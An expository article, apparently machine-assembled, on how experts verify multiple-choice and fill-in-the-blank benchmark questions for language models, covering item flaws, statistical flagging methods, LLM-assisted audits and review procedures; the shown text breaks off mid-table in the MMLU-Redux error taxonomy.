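# Expert verification of multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank questions used to test language models

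## What makes a test question valid, and how questions go wrong

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting which words come next. Researchers compare these models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with recorded answers. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found multiple-choice questions in 40.0% of them. They also found that 81.3% used exact match for at least some of the scoring, meaning that a model's answer counts as right only if it equals the recorded one. Exact match takes little effort and needs no judge, but every mistake in the recorded answers carries over into the score. In expert verification, people who know the subject read the questions to find these mistakes, fix the faulty questions they can and remove the rest.

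### The parts of an item

An item is a test question with its answer key and any options. The stem is the part that poses the question, and the key is the answer scored as correct. The other options are distractors, which the writer intends to be wrong but plausible. In a typical item given in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025), the stem is "Heat, light, and sound are all different forms of what?", the options are fuel, energy, matter and electricity, and the key is energy.

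A cloze item is a text with a blank to fill. *Mask and Cloze* (Matsumori, Okuoka and colleagues, 2022), which presents a program that writes such items for learners of English, begins with this one: "If you want to go to a top university, you should ____ English hard." The key is "study", and the blank is open, so the test taker has to supply the word. If "study", "sleep", "borrow" and "paint" were listed underneath, this would work like any other multiple-choice item, and only "study" would fit. Without the list, "practise" also fits, but a grading program that accepts only "study" will mark it wrong.

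Tests of machines use both kinds. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Machine Reading Comprehension*, define the machine version as restoring a word or name removed from a passage, with an optional list of candidates. Their example comes from a set of news stories in which codes replace names. The model has to work out which code belongs in "producer X will not press charges". Since the answer must be a name that occurs in the story, the names in the story serve as the list of candidates.

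### What a sound item needs

Much of what is known about faulty questions comes from one benchmark, MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding). For *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) compiled 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) reviewed 5,700 of them by hand.

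A reader must be able to understand the stem on its own. One econometrics item in MMLU begins "Consider again the VAR model of equation 16", but the item doesn't include equation 16. (A VAR model is a statistical model of several quantities changing together over time.) Missing context is usually harder to spot than this. The professional law items rely on United States law without specifying it, and Gema and colleagues consider this kind of gap especially hard to catch, presumably because reviewers who assume United States law don't notice the omission.

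Exactly one option has to be defensible. In a formal logic item from MMLU, two of the options differ only in a pair of redundant brackets, yet only one is marked correct. Any logician can settle that case, but questions of everyday judgement are harder. Balepur and colleagues reproduce an item that asks whether Ash, who failed a test but succeeded on retaking it, will feel relieved, accomplished or proud. The key is "accomplished", but the people who rated the options found "proud" the most plausible. In the study the item comes from, raters preferred a distractor more than 20% of the time, and it is hard to say what sort of expert could overrule them.

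The answer key must also mark the defensible option as correct. Wrong keys were the most common fault in MMLU's virology questions, often on simple points such as the description of a pandemic.

Distractors have to be wrong, and also plausible enough that a test taker who does not know the answer might pick them. Haladyna (2022), in *Creating multiple-choice items for testing student learning*, shows what happens otherwise with an item on the most important factor in growing avocados. The options are adequate water, an ideal climate, good luck and a green thumb. Nobody will choose the last two, so a blind guess succeeds half the time instead of a quarter. (The item has a second problem, which Haladyna does not mention: water and climate are both defensible.)

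An open blank has no distractors to check, but its key must include every answer that correctly fills the blank. Matsumori and colleagues gave 40 native English speakers 40 sentences, each with a one-word key, and only about 41% of the 1,600 answers matched. Some of the mismatches were surely due to carelessness, since the participants were paid online workers, but the individual sentences suggest that the keys were often too narrow. For "my own ___ of mind", 90% wrote the key, "peace". For a "rather ___ but pleasant woman", nobody wrote the key, "serious", and many other adjectives would fit. In a sentence about trying to ___ a turn on a motorcycle, the key was "negotiate", which 10% wrote. The typical answer was "make", which the researchers call acceptable.

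### What the testing of people contributed

Educators worked out most of these conditions long ago. Balepur and colleagues trace the multiple-choice format to Frederick Kelly's Kansas Silent Reading Test of 1914, and the US Army was using the format to test soldiers at scale three years later. *A Review of Multiple-Choice Item-Writing Guidelines for Classroom Assessment* (Haladyna, Downing and Rodriguez, 2002) organised decades of advice on writing items into 31 guidelines and checked these against 27 textbooks and 27 research studies and reviews. A university summary, UNM CPL's *Rules for Multiple-Choice Items*, sorts the guidelines into content, format, style, and the writing of stem and options. They include putting the main idea in the stem, having only one correct answer, building distractors from common student errors, and avoiding clues, such as an absolute word or a grammatical mismatch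 that gives a distractor away.

The guidelines were written for classrooms and do not fit language models perfectly. A model won't necessarily choose a wrong option based on a common student error. The guidelines also treat three options as enough because, as Haladyna explains, a fourth and fifth are usually so implausible that no student picks them. Builders of model tests have instead added options. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, raised the number from four to ten, according to the overview *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024). This lowers the expected score from blind guessing from 25% to 10%, but it also means that nine distractors must be wrong instead of three.

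People who write rules for test questions can still put a wrong answer in the key. To illustrate trick questions, Haladyna asks where Panama hats originate and gives the answer as Chile, but they come from Ecuador.

*Seventy Years of Cloze Testing* (Špetla and Foltýnek, 2026) reviews the separate history of the cloze item. Wilson L. Taylor introduced the procedure in 1953 and named it after "closure", the Gestalt psychologists' term for how people mentally complete an unfinished shape. He wanted to measure the readability of a text rather than the ability of a reader. In the standard form, the tester takes a passage of around 300 words, deletes words at a regular interval, such as every fifth or seventh word, and asks people to restore them. Only the original word counts as correct. The total number of correct answers across all readers indicates how readable the passage is.

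Taylor found that, with native speakers, this exact scoring worked almost as well as accepting any word that fits, and took less work. It is reasonable for comparing passages, since good synonyms are marked wrong in all of them, but much less so for grading the person who fills in the blanks. Teachers who graded language learners this way penalised valid answers, and many researchers switched to accepting any word that fits the context. A language model being tested is in the same position as the learner, and it is still usually scored by exact match.

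Taylor also distinguished his cloze procedure from the ordinary sentence-completion test, in which the examiner picks the missing word to test a particular piece of knowledge. He described the deleted words in such tests as "pre-evaluated and selected accordingly" (quoted in Matuschak's notes on Taylor's paper). By that standard, many of today's cloze items are sentence completions. Each blank therefore has to be sound individually, because the score is not an average over a near-random sample of words.

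### Where items come from

Bean and colleagues found that 43.3% of benchmarks used new items written by hand, 42.6% reused items from earlier benchmarks, 38.2% drew on human exams and other existing sources, and 31.2% used items generated by language models. These figures add up to more than 100% because only a third of the benchmarks rely on a single source. Items from each source can be flawed in different ways.

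Exam questions often become faulty when they are copied into a test, even if the originals were correct. Students collected the MMLU questions from free online material, including practice questions for medical licensing and graduate admission tests. Gema and colleagues compared items with their original sources where they could find them. In college chemistry, part of a multi-line question was sometimes copied as option A, and the real option D was lost. Elsewhere, one option had been split into two. Some items had no correct answer, possibly because someone cut five options to four and dropped the right one. In others, the source listed B as the answer and MMLU listed C.

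Other faults come from a question's source or develop as knowledge changes. For a question on how corrupt Ethiopians thought their political parties were in 2013, two reputable sources give conflicting answers. Some machine learning quiz questions rely on outdated knowledge. A benchmark that reuses old questions will keep these faults unless someone checks the questions again.

Crowdworkers, members of the public whom researchers pay online for small tasks, have written many of the items on everyday reasoning. The item about Ash shows one typical problem with such items. Another is habitual wording that lets a model guess the key without understanding the question. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit that uses language models to look for faults in multiple-choice items, flagged two or more writing flaws in 96% of items from CommonsenseQA, which crowdworkers wrote, and in 43% of items from ARC,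 which comes from school science exams. The gap between the two figures is more informative than either figure alone, because the flagging was automatic and a writing flaw is a breach of good practice that need not make the key wrong.

Experts can write items that crowdworkers cannot, but few people can then check them. GPQA is a set of 448 questions by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry. *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* reports that skilled and well-resourced non-experts got only 34% right. Expert assessment put the questions' objectivity at an estimated 74%, so experts could still disagree about many of them.

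Language models write items fastest, but how well they write them is less clear. The survey *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) describes an experiment in which three models used a list of detected flaws to revise items from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. The share of items with at least two flaws fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but 56–68% of the revised items had a new flaw. Software counted the flaws, and no expert confirmed the counts.

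### Validity and reproducibility

Validity is the degree to which a score supports the conclusion someone draws from it. The joint testing standards of three American professional bodies, AERA, APA and NCME, define it similarly and treat it as a property of how scores are interpreted, not of the test itself. A high score on MMLU's medical questions may support the claim that a model knows what licensing exams cover but provide little evidence that it can treat patients.

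The standards describe two ways for an interpretation to fail. A test can measure less than it should. Bean and colleagues give the example of questions from AIME, a no-calculator mathematics competition whose question writers pick numbers that make the arithmetic easy. Even if every item is sound, the score is weak evidence of skill at arithmetic with large numbers. A test can also measure something extra. This happens with flawed items, those whose wording, options or key stop the score from showing whether the answer was right. Part of the score then reflects luct or skill at guessing what the writer had in mind. Experts who read items one by one can remove much of the second problem, but they will mostly miss the first because it lies in the choice of items.

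A result is reproducible if others who repeat the procedure get the same score, or the same verdict on an item. A reproducible score can still be invalid, because if the answer key is wrong, every laboratory that runs the test will mark the same good answer wrong. Verdicts on items are harder to reproduce than scores because they depend on who reviewed the item and what rules they followed. They also depend on records of how the questions were collected. Gema and colleagues had trouble tracing MMLU's errors to their causes because the original collection procedure was poorly documented.

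### Hard items and flawed items

A hard item has a right answer that few test takers find, but a flawed item can have an equally low success rate, so the rate alone cannot distinguish them. *MMGist* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, tested 12 models on 23,250 existing items, and no model solved 695 of them. Manual inspection found that 27.8% of the 695, or roughly 190 items, were defective. The other 500 or so appeared to be just hard. Deleting every item that no model solves would therefore remove mostly good questions.

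Models can also answer flawed items correctly. For *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, experts audited the 20 multiple-choice items that the fewest models answered correctly and 20 that all 21 models answered correctly. They marked 2 of the 40 items for removal and 19 for revision, so at least one flawed item was among those every model answered correctly. In MMLU's professional law and formal logic questions, Gema and colleagues found that models did as well on faulty items as on sound ones, or better. A model that reasons properly should give a different answer from a wrong key, so they suspect that the models had memorised the published answers.

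### Why a few per cent matters more near the top

When MMLU appeared in 2020, the best version of GPT-3 scored 43.9%, against 25% for guessing and an estimated 89.8% for experts. Gema and colleagues later estimated that six or seven in every hundred questions were faulty, which hardly matters when judging a model that misses 56. For a model that misses eight, the faulty questions could account for most of the misses, and a one-point lead over a rival may come from them alone. *MMGist* cites an earlier study by Northcutt and colleagues in which an even lower error rate, an average of 3.3% wrong labels across ten benchmarks, was enough to alter model rankings. As models improve, they answer more of the sound questions correctly, including hard ones, so faulty questions tend to make up more of the remaining misses. A question with a wrong key will keep marking correct answers as failures however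 good the model gets, unless the model has learned the wrong answer.

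## Choosing which questions the experts should read

Most teams don't have enough expert time to check every question in a benchmark the size of MMLU. If two experts each spent five minutes on each of its 15,908 questions, the work would take about 2,650 hours, and the 57 subjects would require many experts. A team therefore has to choose between reading every question, reading a random sample, and reading only the questions that look suspicious.

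Reading every question gives the experts a chance to find every flawed one, and is probably the right choice for a test of a few hundred questions. However, an automatic grader sometimes rejects a right answer because of its format, and reviewers can't detect this from the question and the key alone. They also have to read the models' answers, which makes the work even more expensive.

Reading a random sample takes experts little time and shows roughly what share of a benchmark's questions are flawed. If they read 100 random questions and find 5 flawed ones, the true share is probably between 2% and 11%. But correcting those 5 improves the benchmark very little, because nearly all the flawed questions are outside the sample.

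Experts find the most faults per hour by reading items that have been flagged as suspicious. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, earlier reviewers had marked 88 of 997 items as faulty, so fifty random items would contain four or five of these. With a good flagging method, most of a list of fifty can be faulty. But experts who read only the list will miss any faulty items the method did not flag, and they cannot estimate from the list how many of those there are.

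### Flagging by disagreement

The simplest method is to give the questions to several models and read those where the answers conflict with the key. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) built the corrected "platinum" benchmarks in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* by reading every question that at least one of several leading models missed. They expected good models to disagree with a wrong key, and to disagree with each other about an unclear question. This rule suits tests that models have nearly solved, because on a hard test the experts would have to read almost every question.

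A stricter rule flags an item only if all the models choose the same wrong option. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) applied it to three models' answers on MMStar, a benchmark of 1,500 questions about images, and flagged 134 items (8.9%). Many of these could be mistakes the models share rather than errors in the answer key. When two of the models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 64–74% of the time, compared with 26–27% when the researchers shuffled the pairing of items.

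It also matters which models disagree. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected answers from 114 models on 20,986 items. Some were ordinary multiple-choice questions, and others asked the model to pick the best of several chatbot responses. When they ranked items by how many of the ten strongest models rejected the key, 91.5% of the top 200 had a wrong key. When all the models counted equally, the figure was 73.5%, presumably because weak models miss plenty of good questions. (GPT-5.4 supplied the verdicts behind these percentages after weighing other models' arguments, so they are better for comparing methods than for counting errors.)

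Land and Bikel also checked by hand 27 items on which every chat model disagreed with the key. They judged 22 to be mislabelled and the other five to be matters of taste. In MMGist, only 27.8% of the items that no model solved were defective. The rates probably differ because most of the 27 items asked for an easy comparison between two responses, while MMGist collects hard questions about images. Failure by every model is much stronger evidence of a faulty question when the models should find the question easy.

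### Three statistics

A count of disagreements leaves out how the models did on the rest of the test. Educational testers use this information by building a response matrix, a table with one row for each test taker and one column for each item, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) apply three of the testers' statistics to language models in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*.

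The item-total correlation is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between an item's column, X, and the models' total scores, S:

r = Cov(X, S) / (σ(X) × σ(S))

Here Cov is the covariance and σ( ) is the standard deviation. The correlation ranges from −1 to 1. It is high when the models that get the item right also tend to do well on the whole test. Some testers subtract the item's score from the total, because including it inflates the correlation.

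The tetrachoric correlation between two items is an estimate of the correlation between two hidden, normally distributed quantities, one for each item. A model is assumed to answer an item correctly when that item's quantity passes a threshold. The estimate has the same sign as *ad* − *bc*, where *a* is the share of models that get both items right, *b* the share that get only the first right, *c* the share that get only the second right, and *d* the share that get neither right. Truong and colleagues average each item's correlations with all the other items.

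The scalability coefficient compares an item with all the others at once. In its standard form, it is the sum of the item's covariances with the other items, divided by the largest sum that the items' difficulties would allow. Truong and colleagues use a version that measures the sum against chance variation:

Z = √(n − 1) × Σ Cov(X, Xₖ) / √(Σ Var(X) Var(Xₖ))

The sums run over all the other items *k*, and *n* is the number of test takers. (The paper prints N, its letter for the number of questions, but the standard formula uses test takers. The sign of Z is the same either way.)

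### Why they should not be negative

Suppose that each model has a single level of ability, θ, and that models with a higher θ are more likely to answer each item correctly. Suppose also that among models of equal ability, success on one item does not predict success on another. Results on two items can then vary together only because both depend on θ. Since the chances of success on both items rise with θ, the covariance between the results cannot be negative.

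The covariance of two items equals *ad* − *bc*, so neither it nor the tetrachoric correlation can be negative. The numerator of the scalability coefficient is a sum of these covariances, so the coefficient is also zero or more. An item's covariance with the total score is the same sum plus the item's own variance, which is positive unless all models get the same result on the item, so the item-total correlation is positive too.

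Truong and colleagues argue that anyone who ranks models by average score already assumes a single ability. The average contains all the information about ability in a model's answers only if it doesn't matter which items the model got right. They show that this condition leads to the Rasch model, in which the probability of a right answer is σ(θ − z), where θ is the language model's ability, z is the item's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve rising from 0 to 1.

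These results hold for a whole population of models. In a small group, the estimates can fall below zero by chance.

### An example with ten models

The table shows invented results for ten models on a test of 20 items. Most of the strong models miss item X, and most of the weak ones get it right. Item Y shows the usual pattern, in which strong models do better than weak ones.

| Model | Total score | Item X | Item Y |
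|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 17 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 15 | 0 | 1 |
| E | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| F | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| G | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| H | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| I | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| J | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The five models that got X right have an average total of 9.6, and the five that missed it have an average of 14.4. This gives X an item-total correlation of −0.57. For Y the averages are 15.2 and 8.8, and the correlation is +0.75.

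Only model F got both items right, and only model J got both wrong. Four models got only X right, and four got only Y right. So *ad* − *bc* is 0.1 × 0.1 − 0.4 × 0.4, or −0.15, and the tetrachoric correlation is −0.81. The covariances of X with the other 19 items add up to −1.45, so X's scalability coefficient is also negative.

An expert should now read X. If A, B, C, D and J all chose the same option, that option may well be the right answer, and making it the key would change X's item-total correlation from −0.57 to +0.70. But with only ten models, an item unrelated to ability would have a correlation of −0.57 or lower about one time in twenty, so a long test could contain several such items by chance.

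### Sound items that look faulty

A sound item can have a negative correlation when a distractor is very convincing. Weak models guess and are sometimes right, while stronger models know just enough to fall for the distractor. In *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 189 models on 14 benchmarks and looked for distractors that are the most likely answer at some level of ability. Many recent benchmarks have more than one such distractor per item.

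Land and Bikel had this problem with GPQA, the specialist science benchmark. Their method flagged 6 of 165 items from its Diamond subset, which includes only questions that two independent experts answered correctly. They counted all six as false alarms because they lacked the expertise to judge them. At least one looks doubtful, though. It asks for the "most common sources" of hard-to-spot errors in genomics, and the models' answer differs from the key on whether one more source belongs on the list.

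The assumption of a single ability can also be false. Truong and colleagues work out what happens when answers depend on several abilities:

Cov(Xⱼ, Xₖ) ≈ positive number × λⱼᵀ Σ λₖ

Here λⱼ and λₖ list how much each ability helps on items *j* and *k*, and Σ describes how the abilities vary together across models. If the abilities rise and fall together and none of them hurts performance, the covariance stays positive. It can be negative if models with more of one ability tend to have less of another. For example, if large general models and small models trained mainly on Thai take the same Thai exam, a good question about Thai customs might favour the small models while the rest of the exam favours the large ones.

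Land and Bikel's own method takes a different route from the correlations. They fit a curve to each item:

P(right) = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

The letters have new meanings here: *c* is the success rate of very weak models, *d* is the rate that very strong models approach, *b* is the difficulty, and *a* is the steepness of the curve. They fit the curve twice, with *d* fixed first at 1 and then at 0, and flag the item if the second fit is better, which means that stronger models are less likely to match the key. GPT-5.4 classified 95% of the top 200 items as having wrong keys, compared with 88% for a ranking by low item-total correlation.

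The method missed about two in five of the mislabelled or subjective items. It flagged 874 items, of which 81%, or about 710, had one of these faults. Only 3% of the more than 18,000 unflagged items did, but that still amounts to roughly 550 items.

### What experts found in nine benchmarks

Truong and colleagues took model answers to nine benchmarks from HELM, a public leaderboard, and ranked the questions by average tetrachoric correlation. Reviewers then checked the fifty most suspicious questions in each benchmark.

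| Benchmark | Models | Items | Who checked the fifty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 90 | 997 | A psychologist specialising in mathematics assessment |
| MMLU high school mathematics | 79 | 271 | The same psychologist |
| MedQA (medical board exams) | 91 | 998 | Two licensed medical professionals |
| MMLU clinical knowledge | 79 | 252 | The same two professionals |
| MMLU professional medicine | 79 | 261 | The same two professionals |
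| ThaiExam (school and investment exams) | 40 | 560 | A native Thai speaker |
| AIR-Bench (safety) | 41 | 5,693 | One of its original authors |
| OpenBookQA (everyday science) | 91 | 500 | Checked against public sources such as Wikipedia |
| Five other MMLU subjects | 79 | 565 | Checked against public sources such as Wikipedia |

On the benchmark with the highest confirmation rate, the reviewers judged 42 of the 50 flagged items (84%) to be flawed. The rates for the other benchmarks were lower, but they are hard to compare because the benchmarks differ in size. Fifty items are a fifth of the clinical knowledge questions but less than 1% of AIR-Bench, where the method could pick out only the most extreme cases. The reviewers also read only flagged items, so the results don't show how many flawed items they would have found in a random sample of 50.

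The individual faults are convincing. An econometrics answer key defines a parsimonious model as one that "includes too many variables", which is the opposite of what it means. A ThaiExam question asks how many nouns a passage contains. The answer is seven, but the scanning software had misread the Thai numeral for seven as the similar-looking one for three. An AIR-Bench item written in heavy slang asks for a story about a scheming "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur", to test whether models will produce a negative stereotype. Some models scored better because they interpreted "bird" literally, not as slang for a woman, and wrote about actual birds.

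Vendrow and colleagues had already marked 88 GSM8K items as faulty, so Truong and colleagues could also test how many of these each statistic finds. All three statistics beat two simpler measures of disagreement, but none found every fault, and they missed different ones. Selecting items that any of the three flags finds more faults overall, while selecting only those that all three flag gives a shorter list with a higher share of real faults. The reviewer also found 16 faulty items that the earlier list had missed.

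### How many models, and which

School tests have thousands of test takers, whereas a benchmark often has results from fewer than 100 models, many of them trained on similar data. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, including large models, and updating the selection every quarter. They base this on GSM8K, where the share of flagged items that proved faulty rose as they added models, organisations, larger models and newer releases. Two of their nine benchmarks, ThaiExam and AIR-Bench, have results from far fewer than 60 models.

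Land and Bikel's results suggest that the range is about right, at least for their method. With all 114 models, 98% of the top 100 flagged items had wrong answer keys. The figure was 97% with 57 models, 90% with 29, 85% with 15 and 71% with 7. Each smaller group still included models from weak to strong, so a team with 57 models of similar ability should expect a lower percentage.

### Letting a model read first

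A language model can also read the items before the experts do. Truong and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 the question, the answer key and several models' answers, and asked it to decide whether the item was valid and, if not, to name the type of fault and give a short reason. An expert then only has to check the reasoning.

They tried this on the first 100 GSM8K items, about 30 of which human inspectors judged invalid. They report that o1 identified invalid items with 98% precision, meaning 98% of the items it called invalid were invalid. A single run can't produce that exact figure with only about 30 invalid items, so it may be the share of all 100 verdicts that were right.

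The bigger reservation is that most of the faults o1 found in GSM8K were in the grading. Of the invalid items, about 28 (93.3%) had grading faults, one (3.3%) was ambiguous and one (3.3%) had a wrong key. The grader compared the last number in a model's response with the key, so "15.0" did not match "15". In a question about the price of popsicles and ice cream, it accepted $7 and rejected $7.00. These questions and keys are fine, but the grading software needs fixing. Grading faults should be rarer in multiple-choice tests, where the answer is a letter. With only two other faulty items, the trial provides almost no evidence that o1 can find ambiguous questions or wrong keys.

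Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, used a program called Auto Benchmark Audit to check 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. One agent, a language model that can use tools, collects the files for each task. A second agent inspects the instructions, the software environment and the grading, then records each problem with evidence, a severity rating and a suggested fix. The program reported major problems in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor ones in another 15.1%. Major problems were least common in mathematics, at 13.2% of tasks, and most common in safety, at 42.2%.

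Human reviewers checked 56 of the program's reports of major problems and fully confirmed 73% of them, or 91% counting partial matches. If the stricter rate held everywhere, the share of tasks with major problems would be closer to a fifth than a quarter, though the 56 reports came from only 12 well-known benchmarks. Wang and colleagues also compared the program's reports with 21 problems that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, had fixed independently. The program found 14 of them, or 17 counting partial matches. That is good enough for deciding what to read first, but if the maintainers had relied on exact matches alone, they would have left a third of the known problems in the test.

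Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* that a full audit of this kind costs under $15 for 50 complex bioinformatics tasks, and they recommend it as a complement to human review. At that price per task, auditing all of MMLU would cost less than $5,000. The actual cost should be lower because MMLU's questions are short.

A model that reads the question can also flag an item that the statistics can't, such as one where every model's answer matches the answer key. If all models get the same result on an item, its scores don't vary, so no correlation can be calculated. Land and Bikel had to drop 1,685 items from their analysis because every chat model gave the same answer, which was usually the one marked correct. But the auditing model may misread a question in the same way as the models it is checking, so experts still need to read some of these items.

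### Reading the items that models get right

The *BioEVAL* audit did this on a small scale. Experts from 17 research groups reviewed its 40 items in one shuffled list, without knowing which were hard for the models, and cast 231 votes.

| Items | Keep | Revise | Remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 that the fewest models got right | 4 | 14 | 2 |
| 20 that all models got right | 15 | 5 | 0 |

The difference is too large to attribute to chance (p = 0.0012), so low success rates helped identify flawed items here. In the hardest items, reviewers often found unclear superlatives such as "least important", or more than one defensible answer. But they also wanted to revise five items, a quarter of those that every model had answered correctly, and no method based on model failures would have flagged these. The team withheld all 21 items marked for revision or removal and based the published scores on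 the other 359 of its 380 multiple-choice items. Nobody re-read the 340 items outside the audit, so the 359 may well include more flawed ones.

Reading only the items that models miss also biases the corrected scores. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, 60 of which have wrong answer keys. A model answers 40 of these 60 correctly and is marked wrong. On the other 20, it gives the same wrong answer as the key and is marked right. Experts who read only the items marked wrong will correct 40 keys and leave the other 20 wrong, and the model's score will rise by 4 percentage points. If they corrected all 60, the score would rise by only 2 points, because the model would lose credit for the other 20 items.

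Memorised answers make this worse. Land and Bikel found that one model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with 78% of the suspected wrong labels on tests of chatbot responses, compared with 38% for similar models. They suggest that it may have seen the labels in training, or that its developers tuned it too closely to these benchmarks, but they cannot tell which. An audit that checked only the items this model got wrong would miss most of those labels.

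It helps to check the questions that any of several models missed, because one model may match a wrong answer key where another does not. This still overlooks wrong keys that every model matches, so Vendrow and colleagues call their count of errors a lower bound. Higher scores after an audit are weak evidence that the audit was fair. When Wang and colleagues removed the tasks their program had flagged, average performance rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and by 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. Many of those tasks were probably unfair to the models, but removing tasks that were hard but fair would also have raised the averages.

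Experts should also read a random sample of the items on which the models' answers matched the key. These should be shuffled together with the flagged items, and the experts should not see how the models did, so that they judge both groups by the same standard. If the models matched the key on 800 items and experts find 3 flawed ones in a random 100, the best estimate is that 24 of the 800 are flawed. The range of uncertainty is wide, from about 8 to 68, and a larger sample would narrow it. If the estimate is too high for the purpose of the test, the experts need to read the remaining matched items as well.

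## Organising the expert review

Once a team has a shuffled list of items, it has to decide who reads them, what the readers see first and who settles disagreements. Small differences in these choices can change the result a lot. For the biology and chemistry questions in one well-known benchmark, one review put the share of bad answers at 29% and another put it at 18%, and much of the gap probably comes from how the two groups of reviewers counted.

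### Choosing the reviewers

Each item should go to at least two people who work in its subject and did not write it. A reader from outside the field often can't tell a hard question from a wrong one, which is why Land and Bikel could not judge the GPQA items that their method flagged. The reviewer's specialty has to match the question fairly closely, since a virologist may know no more about insect anatomy than a chemist does. In law and accounting, it helps to have one reviewer from another country, who is more likely to notice an unstated assumption that American rules apply.

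Item writers are poor reviewers of their own items because they know what they meant and read that meaning into an unclear stem. They are more useful later, when somebody disputes the key and they can explain where it came from.

Most teams fall short of this standard. MMLU-Redux, a sample of MMLU re-labelled by Gema and colleagues, was reviewed by 14 experts. These were the researchers themselves, and so small a group can hardly include a specialist in each of 57 subjects. If they were still unsure about an item after looking for evidence, they could mark it "Expert", meaning that it needed someone with more knowledge. Any review needs an option like this, because without it reviewers will guess, and readers won't be able to tell the guesses from the considered verdicts.

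### Answering before seeing the key

The reviewers work separately, and each answers the question before seeing the key. People who see a plausible answer first tend to look for reasons why it is right. If a reviewer has already written down B and the key turns out to be C, the conflict is on record and someone has to explain it. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) describes a similar precaution, in which an expert reworked the calculation for each of its 436 textbook problems before the stored answer was fixed.

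If a reviewer's answer differs from the key, the key may still be right, because experts make mistakes too. After answering, the reviewer therefore sees the key, with the question writer's explanation if there is one, and records whether this changed their mind and why. Under the MMLU-Redux instructions, reviewers instead assessed the wording and then verified MMLU's recorded answer, so they may have accepted some wrong keys that they would not have chosen themselves.

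Asking each reviewer for only one answer can miss items with more than one defensible option. If two options are equally defensible and one of them is the key, each reviewer has an even chance of choosing the key, so two reviewers will both choose it a quarter of the time and the item will look sound. To catch such items, the team should ask reviewers to judge each option separately as defensible, wrong, or dependent on an assumption, which they have to state.

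Reviewers also need to know whether the question asks for the only correct option or the best of those listed. Otherwise one reviewer will flag a question about the most likely diagnosis because two diagnoses are possible, while another will pass it because one is clearly more likely.

### Checking sources and giving reasons

Next, the reviewers check the facts, which protects against faulty memory and outdated knowledge and exposes copying errors. The reviewers for MMLU-Redux searched the web for the exact question and options. If they found the original in a credible source, they looked at the answer given there but still had to decide for themselves whether to accept it. If they found nothing, they looked for evidence in textbooks, government websites and similar sources.

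Reviewers can also confirm a wrong key if they rely on a misleading source. One question in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions, is how long a single-dose ampoule of medicine stays usable after being punctured in a sterile environment. The key is one hour. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for searching the scientific literature, checked the pharmacy standard that the question's writer had cited. Its reviewers concluded that the one-hour limit applies only to vials and that the ampoule should be used immediately, and an independent expert agreed. The reviewers suspect that a slide from a California pharmacy meeting misled the writer, as it often misleads AI research tools.

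Reviewers should also write down a reason for each objection. MMLU-Redux has fields for the type of error, the likely source of the question, a suggested answer and the probable cause of the fault. In an audit of 150 items for *MisleadQA* (2026), a test of how models handle misleading context, reviewers answered three yes-or-no questions about each item. Every "no" required a note and a label, either "Clear issue" or "Unsure". Such records save the person who makes the final decision from starting again, and they keep a vague doubt from being counted as a proven error. But the *MisleadQA* reviewers assumed that the source facts were correct, so they could not have found an answer key based on a false fact.

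### Settling disagreements

If the reviewers disagree, another expert adjudicates by reading their reasons and deciding. Without adjudication, the team has to use a rule such as a majority vote, and the majority can be wrong if only one reviewer knows the relevant paper. Adjudication should start only after all the reviewers have submitted their verdicts. If they discuss an item before then, a confident reviewer may persuade the others, and the team can no longer measure how much the reviewers agreed on their own.

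An expert should also review problems reported by software. The environmental science team found that automated checkers flagged too many problems, so it did not let programs or votes among models decide outcomes. An expert decided whether to repair, regenerate or remove each flagged item. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combined expert screening, repairs by two independent teams and a final adjudication.

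The writer of a disputed item should be able to reply, but someone else should decide. Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam competed for prizes of up to $5,000, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author of the paper. Most were surely honest, but these rewards gave them a reason to defend their answers.

### The MMLU-Redux decision tree

Reviewers may agree that an item is bad but disagree about what is wrong with it, and the repair depends on the fault. Gema and colleagues therefore had their reviewers check, in a fixed order, whether the question was clear and complete, whether the options were clear, whether exactly one option was correct, and whether the answer key gave that option. Reviewers classified an item's error by the first check it failed, and labelled an item "ok" if it passed them all.

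The table shows how each type of error would affect an invented item that asks for the capital of Australia, with the options Sydney, Melbourne, Canberra and Perth. The last column gives the estimated share of MMLU questions with that error.

| Error type | The item with this error | Share of MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear question | The stem asks for the capital of "the country in the previous question" | 2.47% |
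| Unclear options | "Canberra, ACT" has become two options, "Canberra" and "ACT" | 0.44% |
| No correct answer | Brisbane has replaced Canberra | 0.62% |
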